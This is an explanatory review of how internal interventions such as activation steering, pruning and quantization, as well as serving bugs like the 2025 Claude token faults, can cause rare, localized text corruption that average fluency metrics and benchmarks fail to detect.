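# Detecting Rare, Localized Corruption in the Outputs of Internally Modified Language Models

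## What is an internal modification, and how can it corrupt a model's output?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People usually change its behaviour by changing the prompt, the text it starts from. An internal modification instead changes the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while running), or the computation that turns its predictions into text. Researchers make such changes to reduce toxic language, set a persona, make Hindi a model's default language, or learn what some part of the model does. The unmodified model serves as the baseline.

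Some interventions corrupt the output as well as changing it. Corruption here means a stretch of broken text or code that is not part of the intended change. For example, if a model is steered towards Hindi, an answer in good Hindi shows that the intervention worked, but an English answer with two Devanagari letters in the middle of a word is corrupt.

### How a model generates text

The model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then samples one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats the process. Ordinary generation never revises earlier tokens. A setting called temperature adjusts the sampling. The program almost always picks the most likely token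 when the temperature is near zero, and it uses the model's probabilities unchanged when the temperature is 1.

Inside the model, each token position carries a long list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write a layer as two additions, here with a normalising step left out:

h′ = h + attention(h)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

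The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each layer adds to the vector, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for that token. It turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

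### Surprisal, perplexity and fluency ratings

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, and is the negative logarithm of the probability that a scoring model gives the token in its context. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token. For example, if the tokens in a three-token text have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their surprisals are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, using natural logarithms. The average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token were one of four equally likely options. If the third token is instead a broken one with probability 0.001, its surprisal is 6.91, and because the text is so short, this one token raises the average to 3.00 and the perplexity to 20.

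The scoring model is often the unmodified model. Izawa and colleagues feed the steered text back into the model with steering switched off. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) does much the same, and also computes the same quantity on the unsteered model's own answer for comparison. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use a separate model, GPT-2, and add a repetition score, which is the fraction of short token sequences in an output that recur. This score is useful because repeated text can have a low perplexity.

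A second model can also grade the text. This judge receives the question, the answer and written instructions, and generates a number or a label. Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherency, then averaged the scores over 200 answers and five runs. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead had the judge choose one of three labels: normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted. One human annotator checked 102 of the labels and agreed with 94% of them.

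### Activation steering and weight editing

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it generates text. To find the direction, researchers commonly run the model on prompts that bring out a trait and on matched prompts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one set's average from the other's. Izawa and colleagues used five pairs of contrasting instructions with 20 questions each. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into a large set of separate features.

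The researchers then choose a layer, the token positions to steer, and a steering strength. Each time the computation reaches that layer, the program applies

new activation = old activation + strength × direction

or h′ = h + αv. With an invented activation of (2, −1, 0.5), a direction of (0.5, 1, 0) and a strength of 4, the new activation is (4, 3, 0.5). A negative strength pushes the other way and suppresses the trait. The remaining layers take the altered vector as their input, and Eshraghi and colleagues give this as a reason to steer at an intermediate layer: the later layers can work the change into a coherent whole. They can also carry its side effects into everything they compute.

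Weight editing changes the model's stored numbers, so it persists across prompts until someone reverses it. Pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, is one example. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) shows a pruned model that finishes its reasoning, gives the correct answer and then falls into a loop of repeated symbols. A check of the answer alone would pass that output. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its harm. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point to earlier work on "superweights", a tiny number of weights whose removal can wreck a model's behaviour.

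### How a wrong token appears, and what follows it

The added direction shifts the final vector, which changes the scores of all the tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at some position the right token has a probability of 90% and a token in the wrong script has a probability of 0.01%. If steering raises the wrong token's score by 5 and leaves the other scores alone, its weight in the draw grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability rises to about 1.5%. Most draws at this position are still sound. If doubling the strength doubles the increase to 10, the wrong token's probability becomes 69%. Real layers do not transmit the change this simply, but the exponential is one reason why damage that is rare at one strength can be widespread at twice that strength.

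Once the model samples the wrong token, that token becomes part of the context, and every later prediction depends on it. Saha and colleagues describe how continuing in a language becomes easier after a few tokens in it. The same holds for broken text. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) examined long runs in which a model kept generating from its own earlier output. A judge rated 82% of continuations generated without intervention as clean when the context was fully clean, and 28% when it was fully degenerate. The paper counts narrative drift and lapses into a chat assistant's style as degenerate, so these figures cover more than corruption.

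Models sometimes recover from steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered five models towards topics unrelated to the question and counted the answers that broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then improved. With the steering still on, Llama-3.3-70B recovered this way in 3.8% of answers, and the four smaller models in under 1%. In 7,892 trials without steering, no answer restarted. The off-topic text seems to trigger most of the restarts. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7 to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. The steered model corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded.

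These answers had gone off topic, which is a different fault from broken text, and the count misses any recovery without an explicit restart. The 3.8% figure is therefore an unreliable estimate of how often models repair corruption. At higher strengths, the outputs degraded into repetition and recovery became rarer.

### The forms corruption takes

| Form | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The museum opens at nine on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays |
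| Truncation | To reset the router, hold the button for ten seconds and then |
| Wrong-script characters | Take the tablet with a glass of вода after meals. |
| Malformed word | The council approved the new parkiloning rules. |
| Broken syntax in prose | She the letter before had to sent. |
| Broken syntax in code | for item in items) print(item |

Even the simple forms of corruption need precise definitions. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of steered agents that work at a command line, told its judge to report a loop when the same sentence or phrase appears three or more times, verbatim or nearly so. It defined truncation as a step that ends mid-sentence with no complete sentence in any later step. The judge had to ignore everything else, including incoherence, so four of the six examples above would have passed. Truncation can also occur without corruption, because researchers usually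 cap the length of an output. Gao and colleagues capped theirs at 32 tokens and told their judge that a cut-off ending could occur under any label. A formal scheme of defect classes needs rules for such cases before anyone inspects an output.

Corruption is sparse when it affects a small share of outputs or tokens, and localized when it stays within a short stretch of an output or within particular kinds of prompt. Corruption can have one property without the other. If one answer in a thousand is gibberish from start to finish, the corruption is sparse across outputs but covers the whole of each output it affects. If every answer contains one malformed word, the corruption is localized and affects few tokens, but it appears in every output. A model that breaks down only on Hindi prompts has localized corruption, and whether it is also sparse depends on how many of the model's users write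 in Hindi.

### When steered models collapse

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (2026) is the most direct study of these failures. It tested contrastive activation addition, which steers a model with a direction built from contrasting examples, on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a mid-sized open model. The tests used open-ended generation across seven behaviours relevant to alignment. The study sorted the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse and set a quantitative criterion for each. Under certain conditions, collapse set in abruptly. Some behaviours and steering directions were more vulnerable than others, so steering strength alone did not determine whether the output collapsed.

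Other studies also found that the sign of the steering matters, but they differ on which sign is worse. Izawa and colleagues found, for six personas in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that coherency fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a trait than when they suppressed it. They attributed this to amplification pushing the model towards text unlike what it normally generates. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), which steered models on sycophancy, found the reverse in Llama 3.1 8B. At a strength of +6, with no defence in place, 19.0% of 1,550 items were degenerate. At −6 the share was between 25.2% and 57.2%, depending on which defence the researchers had added. Qwen 2.5 and Phi-3.5 Mini stayed under the study's limit of 20% degenerate output at every strength tested, while Mistral 7B had the narrowest stable range. That limit suits a study of sycophancy but would be very lax for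 a product. Neither sign is safe by default, and testing a strength on one model gives little information about its effect on another.

*Generation Collapse* also reports that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept the steering effective. This fits the account of context given above, because early tokens can shape the rest of the output after steering stops. Results from Eshraghi and colleagues partly support this. In Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and repetition both rose as they steered a larger share of tokens, and in Llama 3.1 8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. But steering random tokens worked better than steering a block at the start, so it is unclear which tokens should be left unsteered. The choice of which components to steer also matters. Izawa and colleagues lost much less coherency when they steered three attention heads,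 small components of one layer, instead of the whole residual stream.

For each set-up, Gao and colleagues set the upper end of their range at the smallest strength at which most cases came out corrupted or incoherent.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

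The limits run from 3 to 80, so a strength can't be interpreted without knowing which positions it applies to. Its effect also depends on the length of the direction vector, which varies between studies. A majority rule puts the limit at the far end of the usable range, where most outputs are already bad. Below that limit, the share of corrupted outputs climbed steadily with strength, while expression of the target concept rose to a peak and then fell. The steady climb may be consistent with the abrupt onset in *Generation Collapse*, because the curves average over many concepts and prompts. If each collapses suddenly but at a different strength, the average will still look smooth.

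Some evidence suggests that prompts do differ in this way. Gao and colleagues split each steering direction into a part that fits the individual prompt and a part at right angles to it. When they shrank the second part, corruption appeared later, and removing it gave the most stable outputs. A single direction fits some prompts better than others, so steering at a moderate strength would probably corrupt the outputs for a few prompts and leave the rest intact.

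Loops and truncated answers are the easier failures to count, but steering a model's choice of language may also produce text in the wrong script. Saha and colleagues made Hindi or Spanish the default in Llama-3 8B by adjusting a small set of "language neurons", internal features tied to one language. They list six failures to test for. Two are plainly corruption, at least in their worse forms: English output that loses coherence or stops early, and Hindi that drifts into Latin letters or mixes scripts. A third, leakage into other languages, could leave stray foreign tokens in a sentence. The rest (a stilted register, small shifts of meaning, altered refusals) can occur in well-formed text. All six are listed as risks, without rates, and the evaluation could not have measured a rate for mixed scripts because it treated samples with obvious mixing or transliteration as out of scope.

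*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) measured one side effect of language steering. Strong interventions in the later layers of Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B made the output more repetitive. In the Qwen model, this happened even where the switch from English to Chinese succeeded, so a test that checked only whether the answer was in Chinese would have counted those outputs as successes.

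## Why can average fluency scores look normal when some outputs are corrupted?

Fluency scores measure the quality of the text itself, so they should catch corruption that a check of the intended effect misses. But researchers nearly always report them as averages over many tokens or outputs, and a rare defect barely changes an average. Some defects, such as repetition, even improve the average, because repetitive text is easy for a scoring model to predict.

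### How averaging dilutes a rare defect

Suppose that a share e of the tokens in a model's output is broken, and that each broken token has D more surprisal than the sound token it replaced. If nothing else changes, then

rise in average surprisal = e × D

and perplexity grows by a factor of exp(eD).

For example, if one token in 10,000 is broken and D is 12 nats (the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural), the scoring model assigns a broken token a probability about 160,000 times lower than a sound one. Average surprisal would rise by only 0.0012 nats, and perplexity by about 0.12%, such as from 6.000 to 6.007. If the answers are 500 tokens long, about one in 20 would contain a broken token.

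Surprisal varies a lot from token to token even in good text, and this variation hides small rises. Assume a standard deviation σ of 2.5 nats, and suppose a researcher collects n tokens from each model and compares the two averages. The number needed is

n = 2σ² × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (eD)²

where 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% in a one-sided test and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. This comes to roughly 54 million independent tokens per model. An inspector who recognised every broken token on sight would need far fewer. The chance that n tokens include no broken one is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 tokens.

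| Share of broken tokens | Rise in perplexity | Tokens per model to detect the rise | Tokens for a perfect inspector to meet a broken one (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12.7% | 5,400 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 540,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 54 million | 30,000 |

If the defect is ten times rarer, the inspector needs ten times as many tokens, but the comparison of averages needs 100 times as many because the formula squares e. Most experiments are much too small for the bottom row. With 600 answers of 150 tokens from each model, the comparison can reliably detect a rise of about 3%, or one broken token in 400. A later section covers statistics built for sparse signals, which do better than the plain average.

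The calculation makes both methods look better than they are. Tokens in the same text are not independent, so the average needs more than 54 million of them, and no real inspector is perfect. More seriously, the calculation assumes that the broken tokens are the only difference between the two models. Researchers intervene to change the text, and the intended change also affects perplexity. Pletenev (2026), in *Perturbation, Not Provenance*, found that steering the small model Qwen3-1.7B towards formal writing could cut its perplexity by 28%. Collecting more tokens can't separate a 0.12% rise caused by broken tokens from a fall of that size, because the average shows only their combined effect.

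### How repetition lowers perplexity

After a phrase has repeated a few times, the scoring model gives each of its tokens a high probability. Suppose ordinary tokens average 1 nat of surprisal and tokens in a loop average 0.1. Each looped token then adds 0.9 nats less to the total than an ordinary token would, so 13 of them almost cancel the 12 nats added by one malformed word. A text with both defects can therefore have nearly the same perplexity as a clean text.

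Theory also gives a reason to distrust low perplexity. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied one class of Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They proved that if such a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that has very low perplexity but that the same model predicts wrongly. The theorem does not show how often such sequences occur in practice, and it concerns wrong predictions in general, not just broken text.

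Pletenev tested whether steering could watermark text by leaving a hidden trace that would later identify it as machine-written. He steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B in four directions (formality, sentiment, complexity and a random control) at relative strengths from 0.1 to 0.8. At a strength of 0.6, for example, the added vector is 60% as long as the activation it modifies. Each setting used 200 instruction prompts and three random seeds, which gave 600 completions of up to 150 tokens. Pletenev measured perplexity with the unmodified model and treated a setting as fluent enough to deploy if its perplexity was at most 1.15 times that of unsteered text.

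For formality in Qwen, the perplexity ratio was 0.90 at strength 0.1, 0.84 at 0.2 and 0.72 at 0.4. Pletenev attributes the fall to more generic phrasing, to which the model assigns a higher probability. The ratio rose to 1.15 at 0.6, and at 0.8 the text was too degenerate to score. At 0.6, one completion in ten had collapsed into a repetition loop, including one that repeated variations of "singular and singularly singular", but the text still seemed fluent when judged by perplexity alone. A detector could also distinguish the watermarked text from ordinary text almost perfectly, far better than it could with a standard watermark, so without a check for repetition, strength 0.6 would have looked like a success.

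The low score comes from the text itself, so replacing the scorer does not fix it. The first scorer was the same model without the steering, which might have made it too lenient, so Pletenev scored the text again with a separate model, Llama-3.1-8B. The ratio was 1.13.

Pletenev addressed this with a second rule, which excludes a setting if more than 5% of its completions are empty or repetitive, meaning that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique. In Qwen, this rule excluded formality at 0.6 and complexity at 0.8. In Llama, it excluded only settings that were already excluded by a perplexity limit of ten times the unsteered level. Whether a perplexity limit is enough therefore depends on how a particular model fails.

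The rule suits Pletenev's purpose of discarding ruined settings, but it is too coarse for finding localized corruption. It allows up to 30 collapsed completions in 600, and it misses short loops. The example in the previous section, "The museum opens at nine on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays, on weekdays", would pass because seven of its ten four-word sequences are distinct. A longer answer that ended in the same loop would pass by a wider margin.

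The problem also appears outside watermarking. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and three steering methods on eight models, with 1,000 continuations for each combination of model, method and target concept. One model rated the continuations' fluency from 0 to 2, and another computed their perplexity. Each of the eight models had average scores for each method and for no intervention. Across these 48 pairs of averages, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. The fluency ratings were reasonably sound, matching the researchers' own in 1,004 of 1,188 cases and differing by two points in only 15.

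The continuations show why perplexity did not rank the settings correctly. Steering towards the concept "carrot" made one model repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which is unreadable at length but has low perplexity. A fine-tuned model compared a faint sound to a sock sliding across a drawer, and fluent but unusual sentences like this have high perplexity. Dilution can't explain the incorrect ranking, because each score was an average for a whole setting, and many settings were badly damaged.

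A much simpler measure, the type-token ratio, had a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. It divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It worked because most of the disfluent text was repetitive. But a malformed word would usually count as one more different word and so raise the ratio slightly. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the measure would be sensitive enough for methods that cause subtler damage than repetition.

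### What a mean rating leaves out

Cancellation is less of a problem with a judge model that reads the answer, because it should give repetitive loops a low rating. Averaging still dilutes the effect of corrupted outputs. If a share p of outputs loses d points each, the mean rating falls by p × d.

An experiment by Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, shows how much information a mean retains. They steered Llama-3.2-3B to emphasise particular values, such as social justice, in answers about climate, and tested a correction that keeps steering towards one value from also shifting the others. They had GPT-4o rate the writing quality of answers to 50 questions from 1 to 5. The mean was 4.16 without steering, 3.98 with steering alone and 4.00 with the correction.

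Over 50 answers, the fall from 4.16 to 3.98 is a net loss of nine points. Nine answers could have lost one point each, which would mean slightly rougher style, or three could have dropped from 4 to 1 while the rest stayed the same, which might mean three broken answers. The mean is the same in both cases. The paper gives neither the distribution of ratings nor a count of low ones, but nothing in it suggests that the second case occurred. Pan and colleagues describe the steered text as fluent rather than degenerate, and the extracts they print read normally. The side effect they were studying, emphasis on a value nobody had asked for, appears in otherwise fluent text, and a fluency rating isn't meant to detect it.

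They also report mean perplexity (2.27 without steering, 2.48 with plain steering) and, for the two kinds of steering, median perplexity. A median reduces the influence of a few extreme answers, which is usually an advantage, but here those are the answers of interest.

The rating scale can hide a defect before any scores are averaged. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 steering and baseline methods using SteerScope, a set of tests in which a judge rates fluency as 0, 1 or 2. An answer gets a 2 if it is fluent "with at most minor issues", so one with a single malformed word could get full marks. SteerScope then takes the harmonic mean of each answer's ratings for fluency, relevance to the instruction and expression of the target concept. This mean is zero if any of the three ratings is zero, so a gibberish answer can't make up for its lack of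 fluency by mentioning the right concept. But SteerScope then averages over prompts and concepts, and if one answer in 1,000 falls from 2 to 0, the average falls by only 0.002.

### Benchmarks and final answers

Many researchers instead check for harm with benchmarks, which can miss even widespread damage. Izawa and colleagues compared three common measures with their judge's coherency rating, which collapsed under steering. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, declined modestly, but coherency collapsed at smaller strengths. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherency. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by a similar amount whether steering amplified or suppressed a trait, although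 amplification harmed coherency more. In Llama-3.1-8B, though, it roughly tracked the loss of coherency when steering amplified a trait.

The way the benchmarks generate text probably explains part of this. A multiple-choice question leaves a model little room to write anything broken. Izawa and colleagues also ran MMLU and IFEval at temperature 0, but sampled the answers for the coherency rating at temperature 1. In the previous section's invented example, steering raised the probability of a wrong-script token to 1.5%. That token would appear about once in 67 draws at temperature 1, but almost never at temperature 0. A benchmark run at temperature 0 therefore gives little information about rare defects in a product that samples its answers.

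Benchmarks that grade only the result of a task also don't count errors made along the way. For example, McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards the topic of body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then said it had made a mistake and started again. The judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. Grading only the final attempt would give a score of 75, although a user would have to read both. Even the second attempt contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

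The same study shows that final scores can improve even when first attempts do not. When the researchers added an instruction to stop and get back on track, the share of answers that restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share that restarted and improved rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The average score of the first attempt stayed about the same. Scoring only the final attempts would therefore make steering look less damaging, even though more answers contained a visible false start. These false starts were off topic rather than corrupted, but a grader that looks only at the final attempt would also miss a corrupted passage followed by a good answer.

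An overall score can also hide which outputs an intervention affects. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models to reduce social bias. The steering suppressed stereotyped outputs, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. The aggregate metrics masked this difference. Raedler and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning entangles unrelated behaviours inside the model, which makes steering less precise.

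*Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024) describes a similar masking in compressed models, which are smaller or cheaper versions of an original. Compression can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. If 30 answers change in each direction, accuracy stays the same even though 60 answers have changed. The paper calls these changes flips and reports that compressed models with many flips did worse than the originals at writing free-form text. It concludes that accuracy and perplexity are necessary but not sufficient for evaluating these models.

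Scoring behaviours separately would reveal some of the changes that an aggregate score hides, and it may be possible to choose which behaviours to check. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours and three models. Side effects were common and often asymmetric. Their size depended mainly on the behaviour being steered, and the unsteered model's activations predicted their direction much more accurately than simple baselines did. These side effects were shifts in behaviour, and it is unclear whether the same method could forecast which prompts will produce broken text.

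### What averages do well

Averages can reveal widespread damage with little text. In the first row of the table above, where one token in 100 is broken, detecting the damage takes about 5,400 tokens, or 11 answers of 500 tokens. Severe damage is even easier to detect. When Pletenev steered Qwen in a random direction at strength 0.4, perplexity rose to 5,834 times its unsteered level. Yang and colleagues found that average side effects generally grew along with the intended effect as they increased the steering strength, which is useful when choosing a strength. Macocco and colleagues, despite finding zero correlation, say perplexity may still be suitable for comparing models.

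*A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* says that many steering papers either do not check whether steering degrades performance or check in ways that underestimate the harm. It recommends testing on small versions of popular benchmarks and measuring the change in perplexity on high-quality text.

Scoring the same fixed text with both models makes the comparison much more precise. The researcher can subtract one surprisal from the other at each position, which mostly cancels the variation between easy and hard tokens. The *Perplexity* page in the documentation for llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models, gives an example for quantization, a kind of weight edit that stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit version of LLaMA 3 8B had a perplexity of 6.234 ± 0.038, while its paired difference from the original model was 0.0027 ± 0.0010. An unpaired comparison would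 need nearly 3,000 times as much text to reach that precision.

The gain from pairing is smaller for rare corruption, because a fixed text of good quality contains no broken tokens. If an intervention moves a share e of the probability to broken tokens, the surprisal of the tokens in the text rises by only about e, not eD. In the running illustration this is 0.0001 nats, a twelfth of the earlier figure. If the two models' surprisals are as closely correlated as in the 8-bit case, at 99.96%, the paired comparison needs about 3 million tokens, far fewer than 54 million. But quantizing to about 2 bits lowered the correlation to 89.6%, and at that level the comparison would need about 800 million tokens. Steering strong enough to be useful may also change a model's predictions considerably, so pairing might not help much there.

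A rise in perplexity on fixed text is also hard to interpret. Steering a model towards Hindi makes it assign lower probability to English text, even if it writes no corrupted words. According to llama.cpp, fine-tuning typically raises perplexity even when people rate the outputs as better. Scoring fixed text can also miss repetition loops, because many of them develop when a model continues from its own mistakes, and in this test it only scores text that someone else wrote.

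Paired scores are also useful because they give a change for every token, not only a mean. A 4-bit version of LLaMA 3 8B had a perplexity only 2.8% above the original's, and the median change in the probability of the correct token was about 0.02 percentage points. But for the worst-affected 0.1% of tokens, that probability fell by at least 56 percentage points. Random noise would produce gains and losses of similar size, but the cutoff for the most-improved 0.1% of tokens was a gain of only 27 points. llama.cpp treats such an imbalance as a sign that the model has really worsened.

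## Has corruption of this kind passed the checks on deployed models?

Yes, and the clearest case is from August and September 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first. These checks did not stop the faulty changes, and Anthropic investigated after users complained. The causes were accidental faults in the software that runs the models, not deliberate edits like those in the previous sections.

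### The three Claude faults

Three faults overlapped, and only two of them affected how the models chose tokens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains the mechanisms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises which models were affected and when.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
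| Misrouting | Some requests went to servers set up for longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| TPU misconfiguration | Unlikely tokens sometimes got a high probability | Opus 4 and 4.1; Sonnet 4 | 25 to 28 August; 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | The search for the most probable tokens sometimes returned wrong results | Haiku 3.5; suspected in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 26 August; rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

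The misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. It lowered the quality of answers without disturbing the choice of tokens, so it matters here mainly because it made the evidence harder to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints did not indicate a single cause.

The misconfiguration on Anthropic's servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, produced the foreign characters and the broken code. A change meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in the context. As in the earlier example of a wrong-script token, the program sampled correctly from the wrong probabilities.

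The history of the compiler fault goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. To avoid nonsense, the software first finds the most probable tokens and then samples only from those. The token was dropped because of a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit number formats. As a simplified illustration, suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.4508, which the 16-bit format rounds to about 0.4512. If one step uses the rounded figure as a cutoff and another compares the original figure with it, the software drops the token because 0.4508 is below the cutoff.

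In August 2025 engineers rewrote this code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in how the compiler (the software that translates code into instructions for the chip) handled an approximate search for the most probable tokens. The program used this search because an exact one had been too slow. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the approximate search returned completely wrong results.

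The harm from losing the best token depends on the position. Where several words would do, the reader may notice nothing. But suppose a line of code needs a closing bracket, and the model gives the bracket a probability of 98% and a semicolon 1%. If the bracket is lost, the semicolon's probability rises to 50%. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports only that the third fault made lower-quality responses more frequent, so it is unclear how much of its damage was corruption in the sense used here.

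### Why the checks missed the faults

In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A benchmark that grades only final answers does not count mistakes the model recovers from.

Rarity would have made these faults harder to detect. Anthropic did not publish the share of requests affected by either token-level fault, but at a hypothetical rate of one corrupted answer in 1,000, a 500-question benchmark would have a 61% chance of producing no corrupted answers. If it produced one and the grader marked it wrong, the score would fall by 0.2 percentage points.

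The compiler fault was also hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after the search, and with whether debugging tools were on. The code that Anthropic used to demonstrate the bug gave correct results on ordinary processors, so a test run on those processors would have passed. Privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

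*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running incident report, credits detailed user reports with helping to identify and isolate the bugs. Its 9 September entry lists two faults, whose dates and models match those of the misrouting and the compiler fault. It does not list the misconfiguration, which had ended a week earlier and had the most recognisable symptoms of the three.

### What Anthropic changed

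Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such a test can detect Thai characters in an English answer but would miss a wrong English word or a syntax error made of ordinary characters. Anthropic also replaced the approximate search with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and moved some calculations to the 32-bit format. It promised more sensitive evaluations, evaluations in more places, and better tools for tracing problems that users report.

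One criticism was that this plan relied too much on evaluations. InfoQ quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who said there seemed to be no unit tests, which are small automated tests of individual functions. Hearn noted that Anthropic's code for the compiler bug only printed its results. The criticism seems fair for this bug, because a test could compare the approximate search with an exact one and flag any large disagreement without anyone having to judge text. The test would still have to run on TPUs with the batch sizes that trigger the bug.

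Researchers have since automated a broader version of this comparison. *Ekka* (2026) compares a faulty serving system with a trusted reference implementation to find the source of silent errors, which make answers worse without a crash or warning. This suits software that should reproduce the reference exactly. Steering is meant to change the model's activations, so a difference from the unmodified model does not by itself indicate a fault.

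The Claude incident shows that localized corruption can get past a leading developer's checks, and that a change in the token-generation code can cause it. It can't be used to estimate how often steering or pruning corrupts text. Steering may be easier to test than the compiler fault, because a researcher can apply the same vector to the same prompts as often as needed, whereas the fault appeared intermittently, depending on server conditions.

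### Two other incidents

ChatGPT had a more obvious failure on 20 February 2024, when it gave some users nonsensical answers. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to a change intended to improve the user experience. A language model handles each token as a number, and the fault was in the step that chooses these numbers. Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated pieces of text, so a slightly wrong number can produce a completely wrong word. This happened because kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), gave incorrect results in certain hardware configurations.

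OpenAI identified the cause and fixed the fault. Its account does not give the share of answers affected or describe the checks that the change had passed. The incident confirms that a computation fault can send corrupted text to users, but we can learn little from it about why testing missed the fault. An answer that is nonsense throughout is also much easier to recognise than one with a single foreign word.

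Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) attributes complaints about its coding tool to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The company's evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems. When it later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The case did not involve corrupted tokens, and the part of the system that generates tokens was unaffected, so it supports only the general point that a limited set of tests can miss a real decline.

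### Deliberate hardware faults

Incidents are of little use for estimating rates, because nobody records every faulty computation. Fault-injection experiments can measure rates by causing faults on purpose. While a model runs, researchers flip one or more of the bits (zeros and ones) that store its numbers, then compare the result with a fault-free run. The flips imitate damage from causes such as radiation. Like editing and steering, they change weights or activations, but at random places and with no intended effect.

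In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran over 13 million of these trials. For memory faults, they flipped two bits of one weight, because error-correcting memory repairs single flips. For computational faults, they flipped one or two bits of an activation while the model generated one token. They counted a fault in a maths problem as harmless, or "masked", if the final answer was still right. They divided the failures into subtly wrong outputs and distorted ones, which contained repeated or meaningless tokens.

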